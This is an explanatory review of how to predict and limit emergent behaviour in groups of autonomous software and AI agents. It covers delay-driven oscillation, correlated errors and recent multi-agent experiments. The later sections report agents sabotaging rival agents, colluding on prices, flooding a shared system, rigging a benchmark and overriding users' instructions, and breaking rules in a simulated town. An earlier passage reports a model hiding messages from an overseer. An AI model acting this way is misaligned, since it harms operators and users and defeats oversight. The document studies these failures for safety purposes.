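# Bounding the interactions of autonomous software agents: what is known about predicting and limiting emergent behaviour

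## What does it mean to bound the interactions of autonomous software agents?

An autonomous software agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Share-trading programs that place orders without asking a person are agents. So are AI agents, newer systems in which a large language model makes the choices as they book travel, answer customers or write code. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, identifies an AI agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and begins again. The study does not count a program that returns one answer to one prompt as an agent, because it lacks this loop.

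Agents usually share networks, markets and code repositories with other agents. Even if every agent works as designed, the group can overload or deplete a shared resource, or push prices to levels that no builder intended. Bounding their interactions means setting limits that keep the group within a safe range. One approach is to study how the group behaves and then choose the limits. This assumes that someone can predict the group's behaviour well enough to know what range is safe, and that the agents will behave in much the same way once the limits are in place.

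### Many assistants, one service

Suppose that 1,000 personal assistants, each an AI agent with a different user, look up train fares through one online service. The service accepts 2,000 requests a minute and refuses the rest. Each assistant normally sends one request a minute. When the service refuses a request, the assistant sends three more in the next minute, trying neighbouring times and stations. This rule looks sensible for a single assistant. Then a cancelled train causes a burst of 2,600 requests in one minute. The service refuses 600 of them, so in the next minute the assistants send 1,800 replacements plus their usual 1,000, for a total of 2,800. The total rises to 3,400 the minute after, and then to 5,200. By then the service is refusing most requests, and the assistants' retries alone keep the overload growing.

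The case and its numbers are invented, but the setting is plausible. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list web services among the common resources that companies' agents may soon use or manage, and may quickly deplete without governance. Their low-stakes example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

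The fare service is shared infrastructure, a resource that many agents use and can affect. The number of requests that reach it each minute is a system-level variable, a quantity measured for the whole system and not for any single assistant. The runaway growth is emergent behaviour, a pattern of the whole group that comes from interaction and that no single agent's program specifies. A bound is a limit that someone sets to keep a system-level variable, or a kind of interaction, within a stated range. The service already has one, a rate limit of 2,000 accepted requests a minute. This limit protects the machines, but the refusals it produces also trigger the extra requests.

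This is an open system because the company that runs the service neither designed the assistants nor controls them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The fare service is near the open end of that range, since its owner can refuse requests but cannot rewrite the assistants that send them. Membership also changes. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a fleet of delivery robots in which machines join, break down and are replaced, so any description of the group goes out of date.

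None of this requires learning or intelligence. According to *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026), vehicles that each follow certified, fixed rules can still produce cascades and synchronised movement across a road network. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* says that agents that are each provably safe alone can still deadlock, with every agent waiting for another, or livelock, with all of them acting and none making progress. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues that a regulatory scheme that certifies components one by one will therefore pass a system whose compliant parts do harm together. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but the fare service illustrates it, since an inspector who tested one assistant alone would find nothing wrong.

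"Emergence" has several meanings. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) applies an older taxonomy that counts even a clock as emergent, because its parts work deterministically and together show the time. Philosophers also use the word for two different claims. The weak claim is that the behaviour of the whole follows from the rules of the parts, although an observer may have to run a simulation step by step to find out what it is. The strong claim is that nobody could derive that behaviour, even with complete knowledge of the parts and unlimited computing power, which would make the first half of "understand, then bound" impossible. Only the weak claim is relevant to software agents, because nothing about programs on computers supports the strong one. A few lines of arithmetic were enough to derive the overload above. A real group may have too many agents, or agents whose rules are too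 poorly known, for anyone to do the same calculation, but that is a limit on what observers can know and compute.

### Understanding first, bounding second

The approach breaks down into five steps, which the fare service can illustrate.

1. **Measure how the agents respond.** The object of interest is the response function: the probability that an agent takes an action, given what it sees of the others. Here the measurement is simple. Every refusal leads to three new requests.
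2. **Model the group.** If *x* requests arrive in one minute and *x* is above 2,000, the next minute brings 1,000 + 3(*x* − 2,000).
3. **Find the safe region.** The load stays level when the formula returns the same *x*, which happens at 2,500. A burst of 2,400 shrinks to 2,200, then 1,600, then the usual 1,000. A burst of 2,600 grows without end. The value 2,500 is a tipping point, where a small further change moves the system to a very different state.
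4. **Impose a limit that keeps the system in that region.** Suppose the assistants may replace a refused request only once. The formula becomes 1,000 + (*x* − 2,000), or *x* − 1,000, so any overload falls by 1,000 a minute until it clears. The tipping point has gone.
5. **Check that the limit has not changed the responses.** Users who find their assistants slower may each start a second one. With 2,000 assistants the same formula gives 2,000 + (*x* − 2,000), which is just *x*, and an overload now never clears.

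The model is crude because it treats all assistants as identical and assumes they learn of a refusal immediately, when delays in such news can by themselves destabilise a system. But it does show how much each step depends on the one before. If only 500 new assistants join under the original rule of three, the tipping point drops from 2,500 to 2,250, and an operator who relies on last month's population count will be using the wrong threshold.

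This sequence is a reconstruction. Recent work on AI agents contains its parts, mostly as separate proposals. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), a security roadmap written after a workshop held by Palo Alto Networks, RAND and Schmidt Sciences, lists the "unpredictable dynamics of multi-agent interactions" among the problems that existing security methods handle badly. Nichols and colleagues come closest to bounding when they propose borrowing from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through feedback. Researchers would model AI agents as systems with inputs and outputs, set objectives and constraints, and design corrective feedback to keep an agent's behaviour "within acceptable bounds". This roughly covers steps two to four, but mainly for an agent under its user's control. For groups, they call for ways to detect collusion, which might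 adapt techniques from distributed programming, and for a realistic common test environment, where researchers could in principle make the measurements of step one. They present these as unranked tasks for different people to take up, and do not propose to understand a group's dynamics first and derive its limits from that.

Hammond and colleagues come closer. In their discussion of destabilising dynamics, they treat a group of adapting agents as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how quantities change over time, and name three directions for work. The first is to find out when such systems misbehave, and the second is to develop ways to monitor and stabilise them. The third is regulation, which could require such mechanisms in safety-critical areas: a pause in interactions, or a return to earlier strategies, when behaviour crosses a threshold; limits on the size and frequency of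 learning updates; or a cap on how many agents interact, perhaps through something like congestion pricing. Elsewhere they recommend simulating agent networks with data from real interactions, but they warn that a simulation realistic enough to predict anything may be too complex or take too many resources to analyse. Small models fine-tuned to stand in for large ones might get around this. The three directions are in the right order, but the passage on regulation has no counterpart to step five, and they note that theory and experiment had so far dealt mostly with small abstract games and simple learning programs.

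A shorter version appears in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose companion report on agents has a principle called "Multi-Agent Stability". Under this principle, developers model how errors spread, accumulate and feed back, and they calibrate system-wide controls to failures that are non-linear and depend on the path the system has taken. "Calibrate" implies that the modelling comes first. Official documents also use "bound" more loosely. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, has a section headed "Assess and bound the risks upfront", which refers to the risk of a deployment rather than a measured quantity of a group.

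Step five is the easiest to leave out. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) gives a small example of why it matters. Nine agents driven by language models drew on a shared canvas. The experimenters then gave each agent a word limit. Agents that could describe the emerging collective picture within the limit could act on their descriptions, and the others had to copy a neighbour's pixels. The agents began to erase the boundaries between their drawings, and the forms grew simpler and converged. The limit on description length thus changed how strongly the agents' actions depended on one another. The evidence is weak, because the experimenters wrote the copying into the instructions and wanted convergence. Still, a model of the group based on its behaviour before the limit would have predicted the wrong picture.

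### What a bound can restrict

The most familiar bounds restrict each agent's actions. Nichols and colleagues suggest that a user might limit how many times an agent can send an email or charge a credit card, or how much it can charge. The rule of one replacement per refusal is another bound of this kind.

Other bounds restrict who may interact with whom. A company might let its purchasing agent negotiate only with suppliers on an approved list. The roadmap plans to contain a malicious agent in a similar way, by having the operator revoke the token that authenticates the agent to others so that its requests have no effect.

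A third option is to limit the total use of a resource, whoever uses it. The fare service does this by rejecting every request after the 2,000th in a minute, and a fishing authority does it by setting a quota for a whole lake.

Finally, a bound can apply to the range of a system-level variable such as a price. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops activity when a measured value crosses a threshold. Hammond and colleagues model enforced pauses on the temporary trading halt during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Total use of a resource is also a system-level variable, but an operator can limit it directly by refusing requests over the limit. A price results from what all the participants do, so the operator has to act on whatever produces it. That requires either some idea of the cause or a broad measure such as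 stopping all activity.

Limits on individual agents bound the whole system only if someone also controls the number of agents. If there are 1,000 assistants, counting replacements, and each may send two requests a minute, the total cannot exceed 2,000 a minute. The company can be sure of this without modelling the assistants' behaviour. Adding 500 more assistants under the same rule raises the maximum to 3,000. Nichols and colleagues face a version of this problem when they try to analyse an agent's security piece by piece. Their method cannot sum over every other agent outside the analyst's control, so the analyst has to draw a boundary somewhere.

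### Three ways for a group to fail

Whether a bound helps depends on which kind of failure is a risk. Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether the people in charge wanted the agents to cooperate and by how the agents' objectives relate to each other.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but cannot align their actions to reach it. In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, to make way for emergency vehicles. One copy learned to pull to the right, as in the United States, and the other to pull to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Because the researchers built in the conflict, the result is weak evidence of how often current agents would fail, but it does show that agents can fail to coordinate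 when they follow different conventions, even if each convention works on its own.

They define conflict broadly, as any case in which agents with partly different objectives reach one outcome when another would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. They cite a benchmark called GovSim, in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. The overloaded fare service is a conflict in this sense, although no assistant has a hostile aim. Each looks for a fare for its own user, and nearly all would do better by taking turns.

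Collusion is cooperation that the people in charge don't want, such as sellers keeping prices high together. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues see this as a strong sign that the algorithms had adapted their strategies to collude.

They identify seven risk factors that underlie these failure modes and can operate more or less regardless of the agents' goals: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or capabilities that only the group has) and weaknesses in multi-agent security.

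Because the taxonomy classifies failures by whether cooperation is wanted, a limit that weakens cooperation will tend to reduce collusion and increase the other two kinds of failure. Communication is the clearest case. Agents with the same goal can solve most coordination problems if one announces what it will do and the rest adapt. The fare assistants could use messages to agree on a queue, but the agents that set the fares could use the same channel to agree on prices. A ban on messages between agents would hinder the sellers' collusion but leave the assistants to collide. A milder rule would allow only messages that a monitor can read. The assistants could then still agree on a queue, but the rule would not reliably stop the sellers from colluding. In a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an overseer 26% of the time. Some limits can hinder collusion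 without restricting messages. Hammond and colleagues also cite work in which a coarser grid of permitted prices made collusion harder.

Shared conventions raise a similar difficulty within a single system. A common rule about which way to pull over would have prevented the driving failure. But if every fare assistant must wait exactly sixty seconds after a refusal, all the requests that the service refused in the same second will return together a minute later.

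## Why do agents that each act sensibly produce collective failures?

Fare assistants that all wait sixty seconds after a refusal are following the same rule and acting on information that is a minute old. Either condition can make a group fail even if every member behaves sensibly. Agents with old information correct an imbalance that may already have passed, and so create a new one. When agents err in the same direction, their errors add up, whereas independent errors would mostly cancel.

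Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, showed that agents designed around a single overall goal can still face the same dilemmas as selfish agents. Limited information alone may lead them to fail to maintain a common good that all can use whether or not they contribute.

### Correcting an imbalance that has passed

Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg set out the basic model of delay in 1988. They studied computational ecologies, which are large distributed systems whose agents choose at different times, using local information that may be wrong or out of date. According to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013), they supplied the equation for agents that choose resources using old information, and Kephart, Hogg and Huberman showed in 1989 that simulations agree with it.

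Suppose the fare service runs two identical servers, and 1,000 assistants each pick the one that looks less busy on a status page showing the loads from a minute ago. For simplicity, assume that every assistant chooses again once a minute, and that a server shown with a certain number of users above 500 will have twice that number below 500 in the next minute, and vice versa. If the first server starts with 520 users, it then has 460, 580, 340 and 820. If each deviation from 500 is instead half the previous one, the sequence runs 520, 490, 505, and the load settles near 500. The multiplier, 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, is called the gain, and it measures how strongly a change in one part of the system changes the behaviour of another part. In both cases, each assistant chose sensibly given what it knew.

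Real agents reconsider at different moments, which softens the swings. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, write the model for two resources as

*f*′(*t*) = −*a* [*f*(*t*) − ρ(*f*(*t* − *T*))]

Here *f* is the share of agents using the first resource, *a* is the average rate at which each agent reconsiders, *T* is the age of the information it uses, and the response function ρ is the chance that it prefers the first resource at a given reported share. In any short interval, some agents reconsider and leave their current resource, and a proportion ρ of them then choose the first resource.

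### How much delay is too much

If the two resources are alike, the natural balance is an even split. Let *x* be the deviation from it. Close to the split the response function is nearly a straight line: each extra percentage point of reported users lowers the probability of choosing that resource by *b* percentage points, where *b* is the gain. The equation becomes

*x*′(*t*) = −*a* *x*(*t*) − *a* *b* *x*(*t* − *T*)

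The term −*a* *x*(*t*) always pulls the system back towards the split. The delayed term pushes against the imbalance that existed a time *T* earlier, so it makes the new imbalance worse if the crowd has since switched sides.

To find out whether a disturbance dies away, try a solution of the form *x*(*t*) = e^(λ*t*). It satisfies the equation if λ + *a* + *a* *b* e^(−λ*T*) = 0. Without delay, λ = −*a*(1 + *b*), which is negative, so every small disturbance fades. As the delay grows, the split stays stable until the equation first allows λ = *i*ω, an oscillation that neither grows nor fades. Inserting this value and separating the real and imaginary parts gives two conditions, cos(ω*T*) = −1/*b* and ω = *a* *b* sin(ω*T*). A cosine is never below −1, so no oscillation of this kind can exist when the gain is below 1, and the split is stable however old the news. When the gain is above 1, the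 conditions combine to give ω = *a*√(*b*² − 1), and the split becomes unstable once the delay exceeds

*T* = arccos(−1/*b*) / (*a*√(*b*² − 1))

If agents reconsider once a minute on average (*a* = 1), the critical delay is about 1.21 minutes for a gain of 2 and about 0.47 minutes for a gain of 4. If they reconsider once a second, the delays are about 1.21 and 0.47 seconds, so agents that act faster need proportionally more recent information.

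The gain rises when agents judge payoffs more accurately. Youssefmir and Huberman assume that each agent perceives the difference in payoff between the resources with a random error of typical size σ. When one server is slightly busier, little more than half of the assistants will choose the quieter one if they read the loads badly, but nearly all will if they read them precisely. At an even split, the slope of the response function is proportional to 1/σ, so halving the error doubles the gain. If the gain rises from 2 to 4, the tolerable delay falls from 1.21 to 0.47. More accurate assistants could therefore destabilise servers that less accurate ones had shared without trouble, because they respond more precisely to load readings that are still out of date.

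Uniformity among agents has the same effect. *Beliefs and Cooperation*, by Huberman and Glance, uses an equation of the same form for people deciding whether to contribute to a common good. Its σ covers both imperfect information and the spread of beliefs in the group. Agents with different beliefs change their minds at different points, so the group responds more gradually, much as a poorly informed group would. Delay can destabilise one kind of agent in the model, but Huberman and Glance found that enough extra uncertainty or diversity restores stability at any delay. In the model of two resources, however, more uncertainty also moves the group away from the best allocation and towards equal use of both, whatever their merits.

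### Oscillation, chaos and long periods of calm

Past the critical delay, the linear equation predicts swings that grow without end. A real server cannot have fewer than zero users, and in the full model the swings become lasting oscillations or chaos. Chaos means irregular movement in which tiny initial differences grow until long-run forecasting is impossible.

Huberman and Glance simulated ten "opportunistic" agents, which contribute to a common good but are tempted to stop when most others contribute. With low uncertainty and a delay equal to the average time between an agent's decisions, the number of contributors swung widely. In another run, the delay was four times as long and the agents looked less far ahead. The group then switched at irregular intervals between chaotic movement and near-total free riding. An average over time describes neither condition, and a brief observer would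 see only one of them.

The effect of delay depends on whether agents follow others or react against them. In the same model, agents with "bandwagon" expectations become more willing to contribute as others do, and delay does not affect whether their equilibria are stable. Delay is dangerous when agents react against what others are doing, as they do when they look for an empty server. Agents that follow the crowd are instead vulnerable to cascades, in which each agent that acts makes others more likely to act.

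A group of agents can also appear stable for a long time in a state that will not last. Ceccatto and Huberman (1989), in *Persistence of nonoptimal strategies*, studied metastable states, in which small disturbances die away even though a better state exists. Such states last so long that they are effectively stable, but when the group leaves one, it leaves extremely fast. Huberman and Glance report that the expected wait before the change grows exponentially with the number of agents, while the time the change takes grows only with the logarithm of that number. In one simulation, two cooperating groups of six merged. Free riding was the long-run outcome for a group of twelve, yet cooperation lasted for almost 4,000 time steps before it suddenly collapsed. When the chance that an agent's action misfired rose from 7% to 9%, the collapse came after hundreds of steps. An operator's system could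 therefore be close to a sudden change even if its long record of stability shows no sign of one.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, extends the analysis of delay to agents that learn. In the model, agents gain from breaking a norm, and an institution punishes them more often when it sees more offenders, but it sees them late. The same method gives a critical delay of π/2 divided by the strength of the response, so a sharper response shortens the delay that the system can tolerate. Even a weak response makes the system unstable if the delay is long enough, because the model has nothing that corresponds to the steadying term −*a* *x*(*t*). Itkin also proves that, for a standard family of S-shaped responses, the swings start small just past the threshold and grow continuously with the delay.

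He then simulated 240 agents of three types on a network. Itkin says agents "run away" when the share of offenders crosses a set level in large but bounded swings. Agents with a fixed policy never ran away. Agents that reacted at once to the latest signal were stable in every run without delay, but ran away in 96% of runs once the delay reached 8 steps. Agents that learned from past punishments ran away in 66% of runs at a delay of 20, although only about 42% of their runs were stable even without delay. Itkin concludes that reacting quickly to old signals is what destabilises the population, and that learning partly dampens this effect. This fits the explanation based on gain, but it comes from a single-author preprint about a stylised population. Itkin also cites earlier work on a class of models in which delay never destabilises a mixed equilibrium, so whether delay is dangerous depends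 on the model.

### Diversity as a remedy

In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), Hogg and Huberman propose controlling the chaos with rewards that help effective strategies gain users at the expense of others. The rewards make an almost uniform population diverse, and the system moves in stages from chaos to a stable state. Hogg and Huberman also calculate the minimum diversity the system needs.

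Youssefmir and Huberman show the mechanism in a model whose agents choose among 100 strategies, which differ only in the age of the information they use, from 5 to 45 time units. At the start, 99% of agents use the freshest information. Agents reconsider once per time unit on average, and the payoffs put the equilibrium at about 70% of agents on one resource. The gain at that point works out at roughly 3.4, which gives a critical delay of just under 0.6 time units for a uniform population. Even the freshest information is far older than that, and the load swings chaotically at first. The agents then switch strategies, choosing each one with a probability equal to its users' share of the group's total payoff. After some further swings, the load settles.

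An agent can benefit from older information when a crowd moves in step. Because its information differs in age from the crowd's, it moves at a different time and may reach a resource just as the crowd has left. The rewards favour such agents, and as their number grows they break up the synchronized movement they benefited from. In the equation, many smaller pushes with different delays replace a single large one. During an oscillation, two pushes whose delays differ by half a cycle act in opposite directions and cancel.

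Giving only some of the agents current information can also be enough to keep the balance stable. If a share *p* of them see the current state, their reactions add to the steadying term, which becomes 1 + *pb*, while the delayed term shrinks to (1 − *p*)*b*. The balance is stable against small disturbances at any delay once *p* exceeds (*b* − 1)/(2*b*). This threshold is 25% of agents when the gain *b* is 2 and 37.5% when it is 4, and it never exceeds half.

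The calculation in which the load settled permanently applies to a population so large that random fluctuations vanish. When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 agents, bursts of instability kept interrupting the calm. Once the load is steady, every strategy earns the same reward, so the rewards no longer favour the mix of strategies that produced the stability. Agents keep switching, and the mix drifts at random until it becomes unstable. During the burst that follows, the rewards differ again, which pushes the mix back towards stability. In simulations of 2,000 agents with delays of 0, 3 and 5, faster switching between strategies made the bursts shorter but more frequent. Fixing the mix at a stable point would prevent the drift, but the group could then no longer adapt if the rewards changed.

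The remedy is therefore an incomplete bound, because it returns the system to a safe range after each burst but does not guarantee that the system stays there. It also depends on agents changing strategy according to reward, which the operator of an open system cannot count on. That operator can try to disrupt the rhythm from outside, for example by rejecting requests at random so that the agents do not all return at the same time.

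### Errors that do not average out

The delay equation describes what happens to a disturbance. It leaves out the agents' individual errors on the assumption that they matter less as the group grows, which holds only if the errors are largely independent.

Suppose *N* agents each estimate the same quantity. Every estimate has an error with variance *s*², the average of its square, and the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*. Adding up the errors and squaring the sum produces *N* terms with an average of *s*² and *N*(*N* − 1) cross terms with an average of *rs*². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the group's average error:

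*s*² [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*) *r*]

With 1,000 independent agents, the factor in brackets is 0.001. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 0.1009, about 100 times as large. If each agent is typically wrong by $10, the average of 1,000 agents is typically wrong by about 32 cents if they are independent and about $3.18 if they are correlated. The correlated agents do no better than ten independent ones. Adding another million agents hardly helps, because the variance cannot fall below *rs*².

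*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to traders driven by language models. It splits each trader's action into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between an asset's true value and its price. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, this part is the buying that follows from the $20 gap. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as a response to a recent trend, a news story or the trader's cash limit. It need not be a mistake, but if the non-corrective parts are correlated across traders, adding more traders cannot reduce risk below a certain level.

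To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. They averaged five answers from each model per scenario, removed the part explained by the gap, and compared the remainder across the 21 possible pairs of models. Pairs with higher scores on general tests of ability were more strongly correlated. Ability and whether the two models came from the same company together accounted for 47.5% of the variation between pairs on one measure of ability and 58% on another. Sharing a company made no significant difference by itself. The floor, which is the variance that remains however many models are averaged, was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. Even an unlimited number of models this correlated would therefore average out their non-corrective behaviour only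 about as well as two independent ones.

There are reasons for caution about these figures. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not 21 independent observations, and few pairs can have included two models from the same company. Averaging five answers removes some of each model's own randomness, which raises the measured correlation. Capable models may also agree about an analyst's report because they all interpret it correctly. A higher correlation does not necessarily mean a higher floor, because, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge, better reasoning may also shrink the non-corrective part. Their regressions cover only the correlation.

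### When the shared information is wrong

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random, and the price moved with the balance of orders. Correlation did no harm when the information was accurate. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of language-model traders increased.

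| Model | Order size per unit of mispricing | Average pricing error with only language-model traders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The model that traded most aggressively against a mispricing did best, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three on general tests, did worst because it was the most cautious. But all the traders saw the current price in each round. In the model of two servers, a stronger reaction, or higher gain, reduces the delay the system can tolerate. The ranking might therefore reverse in a market where traders saw old prices, which the simulation did not test.

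A further experiment also showed each trader eight pieces of market commentary in every round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, the language models still kept the price closer to the true value than noise traders alone did. When all eight comments claimed that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high, the pricing error rose steeply as language models replaced noise traders. With no noise traders left, the error was five to seven times that of a market made up only of noise traders. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% under the generic commentary to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet under the misleading commentary.

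This is good evidence that a shared false belief can turn a stabilising group into a destabilising one, but weaker evidence that better models are riskier. The commentary instructed the traders to use the lower estimate, so part of the effect comes from following instructions. The experimenters also supplied much of the correlation by giving every trader the same comments. They did not test what happens when traders receive different misinformation, or whether the floor persists as the number of traders grows. Each condition had only three runs, in a market far simpler than a real one.

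The theory implies that mixing models from different companies would only partly solve the problem. Ross and colleagues divide the non-corrective part further into a component that a family of models shares, a component that all traders share because of their common surroundings, and noise specific to each trader. Mixing families reduces the correlation that comes from shared training, but not the correlation that comes from common surroundings. If the three components were equally large, the correlation between two traders would be two thirds if they came from the same family and one third if they came from different families. False news is one source of the component that all traders share. In the simulated market, the main source was that traders started with identical portfolios, so they reached their cash and inventory limits at about the same time and reacted alike.

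## What has happened when groups of AI agents shared a system?

AI agents that run on the same model often make the same choice without exchanging messages. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how Anthropic started 30 agents on one model at the same time and asked them to build a computer game together. Eighteen of them decided to create a branch (a separate line of work within a code repository) named "mvp-game-loop".

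The names clashed because the agents shared a repository, but the 18 agents would probably have picked the same name even if each had worked alone. A limit on messages can stop agents from influencing one another, but agents with the same training and instructions can still make the same mistake.

The direct way to separate the two causes is to run the same agents alone and in a group, but few studies have done so. Researchers also have less control over conditions in more realistic settings. Anthropic's experiments were the most controlled, followed by a simulated town, a trial of agents with real email accounts and computers, and an attack that nobody planned as a study.

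### Identical agents in controlled experiments

Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run the agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Anthropic does not report the number of agents or the length of the run, but a small group could have made that many requests, since twenty programs polling at that rate would send 2.4 million in a little over an hour.

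The result resembles the overloaded fare service, and both causes seem to have contributed. An agent alone on an idle system might poll just as often, which would be wasteful but harmless. Polling became harmful here because every agent did it and capacity was limited. Anthropic does not report whether the agents responded to refused requests by sending more, as the fare assistants did.

Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents could agree on protocols might prevent such floods, but that success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. Its other experiments support this caution. In one, Anthropic told a swarm of agents to work together and each create something impressive. Over half of them chose one of two projects, a program that renders realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar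 failures, although they could have warned one another. In another, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does it. Although the agents could talk, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time.

The results of the pricing games depended more on interaction between agents. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where sellers with identical costs compete on price, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

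A ban on messages would therefore not have been enough in this market, since sellers could coordinate through the public prices. However, the evidence that they colluded without a message channel is limited. In the textbook version of the game, competition also leads to equal prices, because sellers undercut one another until the price falls to cost. Matching prices are a sign of collusion only if they stay above cost, and Anthropic reports that the prices matched but not how high they were. Identical agents might also choose the same price because they reason the same way. Repeating the game without letting sellers see the board would show how much of the matching came from watching rivals.

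Anthropic compared groups of agents with single agents in a test of shared decisions. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that pointed to the right one were spread among individual members. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, voted for the right option about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent that held all the facts was right nearly every time. The model could evidently do the reasoning, so the groups did worse because the information was divided among agents that did not share it or did not trust a lone dissenter. Anthropic designed the facts to mislead, so the percentages do not indicate how often groups go wrong in ordinary work.

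A second comparison, on finding security flaws in 15 open-source projects, had more mixed results. Forty-five agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Agents that worked independently found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. Anthropic had confined the independent agents to certain parts of the code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside those parts. Within them, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The agents in the group specialised and built their own tools, but they could also search anywhere, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of communication.

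Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a fantasy game in a shared repository. It measured the share of their pull requests, or proposed code changes, that were merged into the main version. This share fell as the swarms grew, most steeply for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, those two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, but few were merged, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code. Assigning roles or making one agent the chief executive changed little, and all the games were bad.

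Interaction between agents probably caused the decline, since one agent's changes mostly conflict with another's. But the effect of adding agents also varied between models. A limit on group size that suited Opus 4.6 would have been needlessly strict for Sonnet 5.

Anthropic describes individual runs, or gives no count of runs, for the queue, the branch names and the pricing games. These results show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often. The agents also shared a model and had nearly identical contexts, which exaggerates conformity. Anthropic expects agents elsewhere to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation, but it ran none of these experiments with people.

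### Three agents with incompatible goals

In Anthropic's most systematic experiment of this kind, three agents were given tasks that they could not all complete. They had to translate the same Python program, running on a shared machine, each into a different language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic observed each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each of several Claude models. It had seen similar behaviour in real deployments.

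With every model, the agents soon treated one another as deliberate obstacles. They disabled one another's accounts, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own, and the sabotage grew more aggressive. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types: one agent locks the others out, all but one give up, all three agree to a truce, or the conflict continues until time runs out.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, but in some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, and the agents then reversed the lockout and made peace. The truce would not undo any service outage an operator suffered during the lockout. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out a plan can also take forceful action sooner.

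A truce was not always what the users wanted either. In many of the successful runs, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. But in several runs with Mythos 5, they held a contest to see which language ran fastest. In one such run, the agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, reasoned about which measurements would look neutral but favour Rust. The other two accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, instead of leaving the decision to the users.

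The sabotage required interaction between agents, but interaction does not fully explain it. Anthropic wrote the conflict into the instructions, and the same conflict ended very differently depending on the model. An operator could have prevented the conflict by giving only one agent permission to change the program, however prone the model was to escalate.

### Ten agents in a simulated town

Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, published in May 2026, describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, which ran for 15 days. Agents had jobs, memories, a town hall where they could pass laws, and more than 120 tools, including ones for punching a neighbour, stealing credits and burning down a building. The rules prohibited all three. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four.

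The figures below are the company's counts of successful punches, thefts and arson attacks, and the number of survivors reported in the accompanying paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026).

| Model behind the agents | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixture of all four models | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
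| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

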